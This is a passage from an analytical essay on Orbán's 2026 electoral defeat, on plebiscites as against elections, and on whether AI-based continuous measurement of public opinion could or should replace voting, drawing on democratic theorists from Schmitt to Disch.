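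ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026), from an international election-observation mission, describes two of the videos that Fidesz's side made with AI. In one, on the party's Facebook page, a young girl asks about her father, who is then executed, presumably in Ukraine. In the other, on Orbán's page, Magyar takes a late-night call from the president of the European Commission. Both posts carried a label saying the video was AI-generated.

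Fidesz could no longer pay to show such material to everyone. Google and Meta, which owns Facebook, had stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU rather than comply with a new transparency law. Some Fidesz candidates got around the ban, but the party mostly had to rely on people choosing to watch and share its posts. Tisza's candidates posted half as often as Fidesz's politicians but reached two to three times as many people.

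On April 12, 2026, a record 79.6 percent of voters turned out. Tisza won 53.2 percent of the vote and 141 of 199 seats, more than the two-thirds majority of 133 needed to change the constitution. Fidesz won 38.6 percent and 52 seats. If the parties that entered parliament had divided the seats in proportion to their votes, Tisza would have had about 109. Fidesz had designed the electoral system that gave Tisza its two-thirds majority, and the same system had given Fidesz one in 2022.

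### Why the methods stopped working

The simplest explanation is the economy. OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, attributes much of Fidesz's earlier support to family benefits and controlled energy prices, and says that the worsening economy after 2022 had come to influence voters significantly. In *Why were Russian disinformation, government propaganda and AI-generated campaigning ineffective* (Teczár 2026), Ágnes Urbán, who heads a Hungarian media-monitoring group, says that predictions based on economic data had performed well and that she may have overestimated the effect of propaganda. But Demeny and Krekó point out that stagnation, corruption and poor public services were not new, and that Fidesz had managed to blame others in earlier elections. Economic discontent also doesn't explain why voters chose Tisza over the older opposition parties.

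Fidesz's warnings about war became less persuasive. The share of Hungarians who perceived a threat of war fell from 46 percent in 2025 to 29 percent in 2026. Political Capital's *Fidesz's political myths have lost their appeal* reports a telephone poll of 1,000 people from late March 2026, in which 62 percent rejected the claim that Ukraine, with EU and NATO help, was trying to draw Hungary into the war. Seventy-eight percent of Fidesz voters believed the claim, but only 23 percent of undecided voters did. In 2022, 61 percent of undecided voters had believed the similar claim about Márki-Zay, though the questions were different.

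Demeny and Krekó give some of the credit to Magyar, who repeatedly warned his supporters that smears were coming, sometimes using leaks from inside the government, so people had heard about the attacks before they came. The polls are consistent with this, but also with fatigue. After four years of war next door, Hungary was still at peace, and Urbán doubts that fear can keep growing past a certain level. Nobody compared voters who had heard Magyar's warnings with similar voters who hadn't.

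Urbán also suggests visible propaganda provoked a backlash. She had studied the people propaganda convinced, but now thinks its effect on everyone else, especially the young, mattered more, because it drove them into politics. She describes Fidesz's AI images as cheap and says most commenters objected to them, even on pro-government pages. Péter Krekó, who directs Political Capital, told Teczár that most voters had seen AI-generated content and strongly disapproved of its use. The high turnout fits the idea of a backlash, but people can disapprove of a video without changing how they vote.

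Local organizing would also explain the turnout, which was 9.4 points higher than in 2022. D-Hub's *Breaking the Spell* (2026) counts more than 2,500 "Tisza Islands", local groups that ran much of their own campaigning, and says that Magyar visited over 700 towns and villages. This let Tisza reach voters without relying on the media that Fidesz's allies owned. But D-Hub supports campaigners against authoritarian governments, so it has reason to favor this explanation. Its account also doesn't compare turnout in places with and without a group.

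Finally, Demeny and Krekó argue that Fidesz misled itself. Its media had said for years that Orbán was uniquely competent and the opposition weak, and much of the governing camp came to believe this and failed to change course. Orbán's remarks about Voks support this argument, as does a pre-election poll from Századvég, a think tank close to Fidesz. In that poll, 54 percent called Magyar a risky choice and 39 percent said the same of Orbán's direction. Almost any newcomer looks riskier than a man who has governed for 16 years, so a Fidesz strategist could easily have found the poll reassuring even though the party was heading for defeat.

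However, Orbán may have been bluffing. Fidesz had long benefited from a belief that it always won, so he had good reason to dismiss bad polls in public even if he believed them. He could read accurate polls in the newspapers, but only Fidesz's internal polls and discussions could show whether he believed them.

These explanations are compatible, and one election can't show how much each contributed. The economy and Magyar's appeal to former Fidesz voters seem the most important, because together they explain why people wanted a change and why they got one this time. Some evidence suggests that AI material backfired, but there is little of it.

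### A defeat after 16 years

Orbán's defeat counts against the idea that control of most of the media is enough to keep a government in office. It is much weaker evidence about what AI could do. Fidesz's known AI material was mainly crude pictures and films for a mass audience, already old-fashioned by late 2026. There is no public evidence that the party used chatbots to talk with voters one by one or tested large numbers of messages on them. A government that had done both and measured opinion accurately might have noticed by 2025 that the war message was failing.

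The defeat also depended on an honest count. ODIHR's observers gave positive assessments of the voting in 99 percent of the polling stations they visited and of almost every count they watched. Tisza's lead of about 900,000 votes would have been hard to hide, and Orbán's government handed over power peacefully. A ruler willing to falsify the count or ignore the result could have survived the same collapse in support, at least for a while. EU membership also mattered, because the advertising bans followed from an EU law that Hungary's parliament had not implemented.

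Fidesz's 16 years in government matter as much as its defeat to anyone worried about lasting power. Four election victories gave the party time to rewrite the constitution, fill the courts and agencies with its appointees, and help its allies take over most of the media. Hungarians who opposed these changes could not undo them until Fidesz had lost much of its support and a credible rival had appeared, and a system that fails only when both happen can last a long time.

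The new government has inherited much of that power. It won 53 percent of the vote, which lets it change the constitution without other parties' support, and within 100 days it had reshaped the presidency, the constitutional court and the judiciary. *Breaking the Spell* notes that this was "not always without controversy" and asks how much latitude defenders of democracy should give Tisza. The government has promised a new constitution that citizens will help draft over 12 to 18 months and then vote on in a referendum.

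## Elections, plebiscites and continuous measurement compared

A plebiscite is a vote of the whole people on a question that the ruler chooses and times. *The Effect of Referendums on Autocratic Survival* (Penadés and Velasco, 2023) uses the same definition. Hungary's promised vote on a new constitution will therefore be a plebiscite if the government alone decides the question and picks a date that suits it, but not if existing law requires the vote and sets its timing. An honest count would not change this.

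An election is a regular vote in which citizens choose between candidates or parties, who then make decisions for them. In continuous measurement, an operator estimates public opinion without pause, from surveys, AI interviews, online text or simulation. Nobody votes, and many of the people whose opinions the operator estimates may never have answered a question.

### Referendums, initiatives and recall votes

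Countries use the words "referendum" and "plebiscite" loosely. Some call any referendum that the government starts a plebiscite, according to *Direct Democracy*, a guide from International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization that supports democracy. Egger and Magni-Berton (2024), in *The Global State of Direct Democracy 2024*, distinguish initiatives, referendums and plebiscites by what citizens can do. An initiative lets citizens propose a law if they collect enough signatures, while a referendum in the strict sense lets them veto one. The Swiss can collect signatures to stop a new law before it takes effect, Italians can repeal an existing law, and the Irish vote automatically on every amendment to their constitution. In a plebiscite, citizens can't propose or veto anything unless their rulers invite them to.

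The campaign group Democracy International defines a plebiscite as a vote in which the same authority writes the proposal and starts the procedure. By this definition, the Brexit vote of 2016 was a plebiscite, since the British government chose to hold it. A plebiscite can therefore be free and fair, and the ruler can lose it.

A recall vote decides whether an official must leave before their term ends. Citizens start it by collecting signatures, and the result is always binding, according to International IDEA's *The instruments of direct democracy*. Egger and Magni-Berton don't count recall as direct democracy, because it only lets voters change who represents them. They suggest that Peruvians use recall so often because Peru gives them no easy way to propose laws.

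Morel (2012) points out in *Referendum* that a referendum on an issue can turn into a vote of confidence in a person. Charles de Gaulle staked his presidency on a 1969 French referendum about regional reform and resigned when he lost.

### Nine differences

The table compares an honest election with a typical plebiscite and with continuous measurement by a government or company.

| | Election | Plebiscite | Continuous measurement |
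|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question? | The law, while parties and candidates supply the choices | The ruler | Whoever runs the system |
| Who sets the date? | The law, at least the latest date | The ruler | Nobody, since it never stops |
| Who is asked? | All adult citizens | All adult citizens | A sample, people who write online, or simulated people |
| Are answers secret? | Yes | In law, but often not in practice | Seldom from the operator |
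| Does each person count equally? | One vote each, though districts can distort the result | One vote each | No, the operator chooses the weights |
| Can anyone recount? | Yes, under the eyes of rival parties | Only if the ruler allows it | Only if the operator releases data and methods |
| Is there time for debate? | Usually weeks or months | As much as the ruler allows | None set aside |
| Is the result public? | Yes | Yes, as the government announces it | Only if the operator publishes it |
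| Can it remove the ruler? | Yes | Only if he has staked his office on it | No |

A ruler who can measure opinion gains a large advantage from choosing when to hold a vote. Suppose his support averages 47 percent and varies from month to month with a standard deviation of 4 points. On a date fixed long in advance, he has about a 23 percent chance of being above 50 percent. If he can track his support for a year and hold the vote in any month, the chance that it exceeds 50 percent in at least one of the 12 months is about 95 percent. This assumes that each month is independent of the last. Real opinion moves more slowly, so his advantage would be smaller but still large.

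Some democracies give leaders part of this advantage. A British prime minister can call an early election when the polls look good, but cannot put one off beyond five years or so. The deadline matters most, because a leader whose support never recovers must still face the voters.

Counting everyone equally matters more for a decision than for an estimate. A pollster with too many Republicans in a sample may give the Democrats more weight, which may well improve the estimate. Nobody would accept those weights in a vote count, because they depend on the pollster's opinion of the country's makeup. Voters also don't have to trust whoever counts their ballots, as long as observers from rival parties can watch and ask for a recount. Someone who doubts a secret opinion dashboard can only run another survey, and there is no agreed way to choose between the two results if they differ.

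### Louis-Napoléon's two plebiscites

French voters elected Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, the nephew of Napoleon I, as president in December 1848. He won about three-quarters of the votes, but the constitution limited him to one four-year term and barred him from running again for four years afterward. When the National Assembly failed to change this rule, he seized power on December 2, 1851, and called a plebiscite for December 20 and 21. Voters answered yes or no to a statement that they wanted to maintain his authority and gave him the power to write a constitution. One answer therefore covered the coup, his future rule and a constitution he had only sketched. According to *Les "2-Décembre" napoléoniens* (2019), more than 7.4 million of 8 million voters said yes.

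The vote was far from free. The government had closed newspapers and printed only yes ballots, so anyone who wanted to vote no had to bring their own. *La Révolution de 1848 en Corrèze* (2018) reproduces an official notice instructing people who wanted to keep Bonaparte to use a ballot marked "oui". The historian Malcolm Crook, writing for Oxford University Press (2015), dates wholly secure voting in France to 1914, when envelopes and polling booths were introduced. Until then, some voters resisted official pressure by writing on their ballots, and an annotated ballot from 1851 survives in the national archives.

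In November 1852 a second plebiscite made Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte emperor, with more than 7.8 million votes in favor. The government proclaimed the result on December 2, the anniversary of his coup and of his uncle's victory at Austerlitz.

Louis-Napoléon might have won an honest vote too, given his landslide in 1848. But the French had been due to elect a new president in 1852, and he replaced that election with a yes-or-no vote on himself, so they could no longer choose someone else.

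Napoleon III's plebiscite majorities did not make him safe. In May 1870, 83 percent of voters approved his latest constitutional reforms. Less than four months later, after the Prussians had defeated his army and captured him, a crowd in Paris helped bring down the empire, and nobody of importance tried to save it.

### Pinochet's mistake and Qatar's last vote

General Augusto Pinochet, who had taken power in Chile in 1973, held a "national consultation" in 1978. He demanded support against a vague foreign threat, partly to establish his position over the other members of the military junta. The consultation raised no question of policy, according to Penadés and Velasco. He won easily, although the opposition secretly distributed leaflets urging people, "Do not say YES when you mean NO."

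In 1988, Chile voted on whether Augusto Pinochet should rule for eight more years, as the constitution written by his regime required. About 56 percent of voters said no. The opposition had its own observers and its own count, and that night the commander of the air force told reporters that the no side had won. Because Pinochet lost, the constitution also required a contested election.

Penadés and Velasco call Pinochet's plebiscite defeat an outlier, since dictators almost never lose plebiscites. They cite evidence that he had rejected alternatives, such as parliamentary elections or a different candidate, because he "lived in a world of make-believe" and was sure he would win. An accurate private poll might have persuaded him to choose one of these alternatives. Continuous measurement would make such defeats even rarer, because a ruler who knows the result in advance can avoid the votes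 he would lose.

In November 2024, Qatar held a referendum that ended elections to the Shura Council, the country's legislature. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman 2026) reports that the emir held the vote only a few weeks after proposing the change. The official result was 90.6 percent in favor. Qataris had elected members of the council only once, in 2021. If they now change their minds, they can't express that in a vote unless the emir calls another one. Regular elections, by contrast, let voters revisit their choice at the end of each term.

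### Whether plebiscites keep dictators in power

Penadés and Velasco studied how plebiscites affected the survival of authoritarian regimes between 1946 and 2008. About 41 percent of the regimes held at least one. The study controlled for the type of regime, its economy and its other elections. In one model, regimes that held a plebiscite were over 27 percent less at risk of collapse at any given time. In another, they lasted over 46 percent longer. Penadés and Velasco suggest that a huge yes vote, even one that few people believe, keeps opponents from learning how many they are. Coups were rarer for about a decade after a plebiscite, and then the effect disappeared. The evidence for an effect on mass protest was weaker.

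These figures probably overstate the effect. In the survival models, a regime counts as plebiscitary if it ever held a plebiscite, and a regime that lasts 30 years has far more chances to hold one than a regime that falls after two years. Plebiscites tend to come early in a regime's life, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. A dictator who can organize a 95 percent yes vote is also likely to be strong already, which may explain part of the regime's survival.

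*Explaining the Paradox of Plebiscites* (Qvortrup, O'Leary and Wintrobe, 2018) examines 162 referendums held in autocratic and other unfree states since 1800. Results of 99 percent tended to occur in ethnically divided autocracies and, to some extent, under personal tyrants, but generally not in communist states. A free public rarely agrees so completely, so such a figure is evidence of control. Swissinfo's *Voting until you get the result you want* says that leaders of half-democratic countries use plebiscites to get around parliaments and courts.

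Referendums have a better record in democracies. Qvortrup (2017), in *The Rise of Referendums*, finds that populist leaders who pushed for referendums generally did not get the result they wanted. A leader who sets the question and the date can still lose if other people can campaign and count the votes.

### A forecast that is never wrong

Suppose a system has forecast every election exactly for 20 years, and the government proposes to save the cost of the next one by installing the predicted winner. By assumption, the same person would take office either way, so it may seem that nothing is lost.

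A forecast that replaces an election has to predict how people would vote after a campaign, but parties will not campaign for an election that nobody will hold. Even if the system could simulate the campaign, citizens would not have heard the arguments, and the losing side would not have had a chance to make them. The loss might be small if this happened once, with a system that everyone trusted. But each cancelled election removes the only test of the next forecast, so after ten years without an election, nobody could tell a false forecast from a true one.

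On one view, voting gives someone the right to govern, which even a correct forecast can't do because it only describes the voters. Similarly, a bank may know that a customer would sign a loan agreement, but the customer owes nothing until they sign. People who value elections only for picking the right winner will find this unconvincing, though they still need a way to check that the winner is right.

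**Who owns the system.** A perfect forecasting record doesn't prove that the system's owner is neutral. Suppose 46 percent of voters firmly support the government, 48 percent firmly support the opposition, and 6 percent vote for whoever the published forecast says will win. A forecast that the government will win with 52 percent would come true, and so would a forecast that the opposition will win with 54 percent. The owner could therefore choose every winner, always be right, and cite that record to argue that elections are unnecessary. The experiments on Vladimir Putin's popularity suggest that some people do follow a reported majority, although nobody knows whether as many as 6 percent would do so in a free election. An independent commission could run the system instead, but then politics would center on who appoints its members.

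**Who sees the forecast.** If only the ruler sees a forecast that he will lose next year, he has a year to repair the water supply, change the electoral law or arrest his rival. *Authoritarian Elections*, a game-theoretic study, concludes that a dictator who learns he is unpopular will reveal it only if he is weak, while a strong one will hide it and commit fraud. An election can give a weak dictator with almost no support a peaceful way out by showing him that fighting would be hopeless. If everyone could run the forecasting system and get the same answer, all citizens would learn the result together, which is one important benefit of elections.

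If people didn't know that continuous measurement had replaced their vote, something they wrote to a chatbot about the price of food could help choose the government without their intending it. If they did know, they would have a reason to behave differently. Supporters would write enthusiastic posts, and parties would pay others to do the same. The system would have learned from people who weren't trying to influence it, so even if it had measured opinion accurately before, it might not do so once it decided who governs.

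Isaac Asimov explored the last case in his story "Franchise" (1955). Computers had recently become famous for forecasting elections after UNIVAC correctly predicted Dwight Eisenhower's 1952 landslide. In the story, a giant computer named Multivac has so much data on the country that it needs to interview only one citizen, the voter of the year, before choosing who will govern. Norman Muller, a shop clerk from Indiana, answers questions on subjects such as the price of eggs, but not on whom he prefers. He goes home proud of having exercised his right to vote, and no other citizen can check how the machine used his answers.

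### Schmitt's device

In 1928 the German constitutional lawyer Carl Schmitt imagined something closer to continuous measurement. Everyone would have a device at home for expressing opinions on political questions at any time, and a central office would only have to read off the total. Schmitt thought this would prove that politics had become entirely private, rather than especially democratic, because the sum of millions of private opinions is not a public opinion. Blumer made much the same objection to polls 20 years later.

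Schmitt's alternative was acclamation, in which people assemble and call out their approval or rejection. He thought even the secret ballot was undemocratic in principle, since it isolates citizens at the moment of decision. This remedy is much worse than the problem, because people in a crowd can see who isn't cheering. A ruler who relies on cheers learns little about what people really think, just as Nero learned little from his applause. Schmitt joined the Nazi party in 1933, and Hitler later won several plebiscites by enormous majorities.

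Schmitt's first point is still a good one, because people who only press a button at home never have to answer anyone who disagrees. But voters can argue in public for months and then vote in secret, so a secret ballot does not have to make politics private. A more practical danger of the device is that the central office's staff would choose the questions and might be able to see who gave which answer.

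### The case for continuous measurement

If a government that faces elections every four years makes a mistake at a random moment, voters will wait two years on average before they can judge it at the polls. A government that measures opinion every day could hear about the mistake within a week, when it might be much easier to fix.

Elections also combine many questions into one. Suppose parties A and B disagree about schools, taxes and roads, and each voter chooses the party they agree with on at least two of the three issues.

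| Share of voters | Schools | Taxes | Roads | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | A | A | B | A |
| 20% | A | B | A | A |
| 20% | B | A | A | A |
| 40% | B | B | B | B |

Party A can win an election by 60 percent to 40 even though 60 percent of voters prefer party B's policy on each of three issues. A government that looked only at the election result would be wrong about what most voters want on all three, and a decent survey would have corrected the mistake.

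Measurement can also include people who don't vote. Suppose turnout is 60 percent, and 52 percent of voters but only 40 percent of nonvoters favor a policy. A vote would show majority support, even though only about 47 percent of the whole public favors the policy (0.6 × 52 + 0.4 × 40).

AI could also make participation easier and let people express their views in more detail. The forum post *LLMs may enable direct democracy at scale* discusses a system in which citizens write down what they care about and a language model combines their texts into proposals for laws. People could address the matters that affect them without needing an opinion on everything else. Revel and Pénigaud compare this kind of tool with citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people study and discuss an issue for weeks. Only about 8 to 13 percent of those invited typically accept. An AI tool could include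 far more people, translate between their languages, and help those who find writing difficult. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, also sees AI as a way to overcome practical limits on who can deliberate, but warns that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern it.

These are strong reasons to listen to people between elections, but they don't justify replacing elections with the results. Doing so would have three main problems.

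### Responsibility, gaming and the missing handover

Survey respondents don't have to accept the consequences of their answers. A respondent can ask for lower taxes on Monday and better hospitals on Tuesday, whereas a voter usually has to choose a party that will do more of one and less of the other. Voters also know that they are choosing a government they will live under for years, even though a single ballot almost never decides an election and individual voters therefore bear little responsibility for the result.

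When a measure of public opinion decides who keeps power, people also have more reason to manipulate it. Naidu's district heads already have reason to raise their satisfaction scores by whatever means are quickest, although only their standing with him is at stake. Politicians manipulate elections too, by redrawing districts or stuffing ballot boxes, but rival parties know which few things to guard, such as the voter lists and the ballots. A system that draws on everything people write online is harder to guard, because any of that writing can be a target and fake accounts can add to it.

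The third problem is that continuous measurement has no moment at which power must change hands. A rule could create one by requiring the leader to resign if support falls below 40 percent. Suppose true support is a steady 43 percent, and a perfectly random poll of 1,000 people appears each day. Each poll has about a 2.8 percent chance of showing support below 40 percent, so over 30 days the leader has a 57 percent chance of losing office through bad luck. Averaging the polls over several months would solve this, but somebody would have to decide which months count, who does the averaging, and when the result becomes final. Rules that settled those questions would recreate much of an election, with a sample in place of the voters. A recall vote is a better way to remove a leader early, because a petition starts it and a countable vote decides it.

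Fixed terms also let leaders do unpopular things that take time to work. A mayor's support may fall 10 points when the first bills for a new water charge arrive, then recover two years later when the taps run all day. In early 1995 Bill Clinton lent Mexico billions of dollars to end a financial crisis, although most Americans opposed a rescue. He won reelection in 1996, and Mexico finished repaying the loan two months later, ahead of schedule. A president who could lose office over one bad week would have had a strong reason to refuse the loan.

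The same protection helps leaders whose unpopular decisions are bad, and it encourages leaders to put painful measures early in the term and handouts near the end. The protection is tolerable because the term ends. A leader who treats high approval ratings as permission to stay longer keeps the protection without the time limit that justified it.

### Altman's permanent plebiscite

Altman uses the term "permanent plebiscite" for a system in which leaders continually submit decisions to the people's immediate mood, with no institutions to balance it. He sees Orbán's Voks 2025 as a step toward it. He prefers "augmented deliberation", in which AI helps people reason about a decision instead of just counting their preferences faster.

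Altman's main concern, though, is initiatives that citizens start. An initiative used to require lawyers to draft a text, volunteers to collect signatures and money to campaign. Those requirements filtered out most proposals, and he thinks AI will remove them. In his imagined example, set in 2029, people with hidden funding use AI to find public anxiety about immigration in a European country. The AI drafts a law for mass deportation, directs volunteers to likely signers, and creates thousands of fake citizens who argue for it online. The law passes with 58 percent of the vote, although every formal rule about initiatives has worked as intended.

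By the definitions above, this is not a plebiscite, because the ruler controls neither the question nor the date. But the difference shrinks if a ruling party, or anyone rich enough, can produce a "citizens'" initiative whenever it likes. Schmitt wrote that if a large party set up an office to file initiatives constantly, they would be party petitions and no longer popular ones.

Experiments support some parts of Altman's scenario better than others. In the largest experiment on AI persuasion, personalization added very little, which is evidence against his claim that tailoring a message to each voter's values makes it "vastly more effective than any broadcast message". Chatbots did get more people to sign real petitions, which supports his worry about signatures. But campaigns struggle to get people to talk with chatbots at all, and a proposal that qualifies for the ballot still has to win.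 Altman has also argued that initiatives can relieve public anger when a country has strong civic groups and time to debate, so the danger is greatest where both are missing.

### Why AI readings should not bind

Revel and Pénigaud reject the idea of binding a government to follow a detailed picture of what people want, drawn by AI from everyone's own words, in place of the much cruder picture that voting gives. They do think such pictures could help a society understand itself.

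They start from the claim that there is no single collective will for a machine to find. In their example, seven voters rank three options. Four rank them a, b, c; two rank them b, c, a; and one ranks them c, b, a. If each person votes for their favorite, a wins with four votes. If a first place earns 2 points and a second place earns 1, b wins with 9 points to 8 for a. Both rules are reasonable, and the voters' answers were honest and complete. A more accurate AI would not resolve the disagreement, because someone still has to choose the rule, and that choice may determine the winner.

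They then give three reasons against binding use. First, people can consent to a way of transferring power only if they understand it and can see that everyone else does too. People can follow a count of ballots, but they can't follow how a language model turns a million essays into one conclusion, and "one cannot commit to something one does not understand". Few voters could explain how their country turns votes into seats either, but those formulas are public, and anyone who doubts the result can redo the arithmetic.

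The second reason concerns equal control and accountability. Citizens can't verify that the model gave each person's words the same weight. They also can't hold the model responsible afterwards, since it can produce a plausible justification for almost any outcome and loses nothing if it was wrong. An official could take responsibility for following the model's advice, but that would answer part of the objection only if the official were free to reject the advice, and then the advice would not be binding.

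The third reason is that people might defer blindly to a system they believed was wiser than they are. Nobody would feel qualified to challenge it, and citizens would lose their standing as people whose own claims count. Better technology could weaken the first two reasons, for example by letting researchers trace exactly how a model reached its summary, but it would strengthen the third.

Revel and Pénigaud also defend the gap between what the people want and what any leader or system says they want. A government that admits this gap exists has to let others claim that it has misunderstood the public. If a ruler could say that a machine had measured the people's will perfectly, he could treat his opponents as enemies of the people they belong to. He could do this even if the reading were not legally binding, as Orbán did with a vote that had no legal force. Keeping AI readings legally advisory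 therefore protects opponents only in part, and they also need to be able to publish their own readings.

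## Legitimacy as doing what the people want

A ruler can make policy match public opinion by changing the policy or changing the opinion. The difference matters if, as many people believe, a government gets its right to rule from doing what the people want. Orbán relied on this belief when he said he would speak for more than two million Hungarians. On this view, a government that measured opinion well could become more legitimate by following the public more closely. But a government that was good at persuasion could gain the same legitimacy without changing its policies.

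### Following voters now or later

Responsiveness is how closely a government's actions follow what the public wants. In *Polyarchy* (1971), the political scientist Robert Dahl treated continuing responsiveness to citizens, considered as political equals, as a key characteristic of democracy. Researchers often test for responsiveness by comparing polls with laws, although *False Starts, Dead Ends, and New Opportunities in Public Opinion Research* argues that this focus on policy preferences is not dominant among democratic theorists.

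Some representatives act as delegates, who do what their constituents ask, and others as trustees, who do what they themselves think best. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative who sacrificed his judgment to their opinion would betray them (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*). Six years later he had lost so much support there that he withdrew from the election. Rymon (2025), in *Of the People, By the Algorithm*, expects that real-time information about what citizens want will leave representatives less room to use their own judgment.

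*Rethinking Representation* (Mansbridge, 2003) describes anticipatory representation, in which leaders act on what they think voters will reward at the next election, regardless of what they promised at the last one. Leaders who do this fit neither role. Suppose a mayor promised not to charge for water. Only 35 percent of voters support a charge today, but she expects 55 percent to support it at the next election in three years, once new pipes have ended the shortages. Her promise rules out the charge, but she should introduce it if she is trying to please the voters who will judge her then.

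The mayor could get her 55 percent because the pipes work, or because she spends three years telling people that they work. Her forecast of what voters will want therefore depends partly on how well she expects her own advertising to work. Mansbridge asked whether representatives educate or manipulate voters between elections. Comparing one poll with one law can't answer that question, because the answer depends on the whole exchange between voters, politicians and the press.

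### Trusting a leader

Körösényi, a Hungarian political scientist, says that in the usual picture of democracy, leaders follow their voters and so become little more than administrators. He calls this "leaderless democracy", a term he takes from the German sociologist Max Weber. Weber wanted leaders with their own convictions, whom the people would choose for their personal qualities in something close to a plebiscite. According to his widow's biography of him, Weber told General Erich Ludendorff in 1919 that in a democracy the people choose a leader they trust, who then tells them to be quiet and obey, and that they can send him to the gallows if he makes mistakes.

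In plebiscitary leadership of this kind, the people's will consists of trust in a person and indicates little about which policies they want. Such leadership is therefore more vulnerable to persuasion than responsiveness is. People can see the effect of a water charge on their own bills, but most know a leader's character only from what they see and hear about him.

The American political theorist Jeffrey Green defends plebiscitary leadership in *The Eyes of the People* (2010). He starts from the fact that most citizens watch politics far more than they take part in it and have no settled opinion on most government decisions. He therefore thinks the people's power should lie in watching their leaders. His standard is candor, which requires leaders to appear in public under conditions they don't control, such as a hostile press conference or a public inquiry. A leader who had appeared only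 in his own videos would fail this standard even with an approval rating of 80 percent.

Nadia Urbinati, a political theorist at Columbia University, objects in *Democracy Disfigured* (2014) that plebiscitary leadership turns citizens into an audience. An audience can judge what leaders present to it but can't demand something different. Urbinati argues that democracy needs both votes and an open forum in which citizens speak, organize and criticize, and that plebiscitary leadership weakens the forum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks representatives should advocate for their constituents and disagree on their behalf.

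Urbinati seems right that watching leaders is not enough. Silvio Berlusconi was constantly on television as prime minister, and Italians learned a lot about his private life, but he also owned the country's main commercial channels. Still, Green's standard has an advantage over approval ratings, because a leader can't meet it just by becoming popular. AI could weaken that standard, since a leader who had rehearsed with thousands of simulated interviewers would face fewer surprises in a real interview.

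### The circularity problem

The difficulty with basing legitimacy on what people want can be put as a short argument:

1. Rule is legitimate if policy matches the people's preferences.
2. The ruler can produce those preferences.
3. So the ruler can produce the legitimacy of his own rule.

The conclusion follows only if a match between what rulers do and what people want is enough for legitimacy. If legitimacy also requires, say, fair elections, the ruler can produce only part of it. But the conclusion damages the simple view that a match is enough, because a right to rule is supposed to limit rulers, and a ruler who can change what people want can always produce a match.

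Suppose two governments each have ten policies, only four of which have majority support. One replaces the six unpopular policies with popular ones, and the other persuades people to support them. Both governments now have majority support for all ten policies, and even a perfect poll could not show which one had changed public opinion.

Checking whether opinion or policy changed first doesn't solve this problem. If a government spends a year building support for a water charge and only then announces it, opinion will have changed before policy. A researcher who didn't know about the campaign would take this as a good example of responsiveness.

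The second premise is only partly true so far. Clinton's staff could not save his health care plan, and most of the effect of chatbots on opinion fades within months. But a ruler can build on support that already exists. If 47 percent of people support a policy, persuading another 4 percent gives it a majority. In Kunievsky's model, a ruler can shift opinion further as persuasion gets cheaper.

The argument fails if the philosopher Bernard Williams was right that people's acceptance of a justification for power does not count when the power itself produced that acceptance. He was thinking of coercion, and it is harder to say when acceptance produced by persuasion should not count either. Weber's own use of "legitimacy" avoids the problem, but only because he meant people's *belief* that a ruler has the right to rule. A ruler can produce that belief, but it doesn't follow that he then has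 the right.

### From Schumpeter to Druckman

Joseph Schumpeter, an Austrian economist, made the second premise famous in 1942, when he wrote in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* that the popular will in politics is "largely not a genuine but a manufactured will". He thought party advertising and slogans were "of the essence of politics" (reprinted in Harper's, *Schumpeter on Political Parties*, 2008). But he allowed that groups have real wishes, which have no political effect until a leader takes them up (Essential Scholars, *Democracy, Public Choice, and Government Policy*, 2022).

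Schumpeter responded by giving up the first premise. He defined democracy as a method in which politicians gain the power to decide by competing for votes. He had considered defining it as government that the people approve of, but rejected this because many kings and dictators had the fervent support of nearly all their subjects. His definition escapes the circle, because a dictator who is loved still hasn't won a competition for votes. But under this definition, elections no longer show that the government does what people want, which was the appeal of the original view.

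Hanna Pitkin tried to keep more of that view in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). She held that representatives must act in people's interests and be responsive to their wishes. Representatives need not follow those wishes, but the people must be able to judge for themselves and must not object to what the representative does in their name. A persuasive ruler can prevent objections, so Pitkin's account depends on the requirement to act in people's interests. As an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, she never adequately explained how to identify those interests. She fell back on judging representatives by the reasons they give when they go against people's wishes.

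People choose differently when a medical program is described as saving 200 of 600 people than when it is described as letting 400 die, although the result is the same. If preferences depend on wording, it is unclear which of them a responsive government should follow. James Druckman, who studied presidents' private polls with Jacobs, found in experiments published in 2004 that the effect of wording shrank or vanished when people also read the opposite version, or discussed the problem with people who had read it. Preferences may therefore be less arbitrary when people hear more than one side.

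### Disch's reply

Political theorist Lisa Disch thinks the argument wrongly assumes that voters already have preferences, which representatives then carry to the legislature. Disch (2011) describes a "dilemma of democratic competence," in which researchers expect governments to respond to preferences, find that preferences depend on context, and conclude that something is wrong with voters. She blames the expectation instead, because representation always helps to form preferences. The fact that a leader influenced them is therefore no objection by itself.

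In Democracy Paradox's *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership* (2022), Disch recalls that ordinary Americans in the 1970s did not start worrying about lead in gasoline on their own. Others raised the issue and persuaded them to pay more for unleaded fuel. Few people would call the resulting policy illegitimate for that reason. She adds that the wealthiest people are the most likely to organize without leaders, when they feel their property is under threat. Counting only spontaneous demands would therefore favor the rich.

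Disch also describes a "constituency paradox". People want to control their representatives but also want them to offer ideas the people had not thought of, and no representative can fully satisfy both wants.

This reply refutes the claim that all influence from a ruler spoils a preference. It doesn't show that all influence is acceptable, and Disch doesn't think it is. She counts the search for weapons in Iraq before the 2003 war as manipulation, because in her account the American and British leaders had already decided to invade and staged an investigation to win public support. She considers this worse than an ordinary lie.

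For Disch, "reflexivity" makes representation democratic. It is a property of the whole political system, which is reflexive, roughly, if it encourages people to object to what others do in their name. In *Seeing Like a Representative* (in Gentile Fusillo 2022), she suggests asking which groups a system mobilizes and which it pushes aside. This question is more useful for judging a country than a single policy. If a government has just raised support for a water charge from 40 to 55 percent, people need to know whether the new majority should count.

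### Three repairs

**Independence.** The simplest repair is to count only preferences that formed independently of the ruler, but taken literally, this excludes too much. A Hungarian who was five when Orbán took office in 2010 was 21 when he lost, and hardly any of her political views could have formed without his influence. The rule would also exclude views that people hold because a government persuaded them with a good argument.

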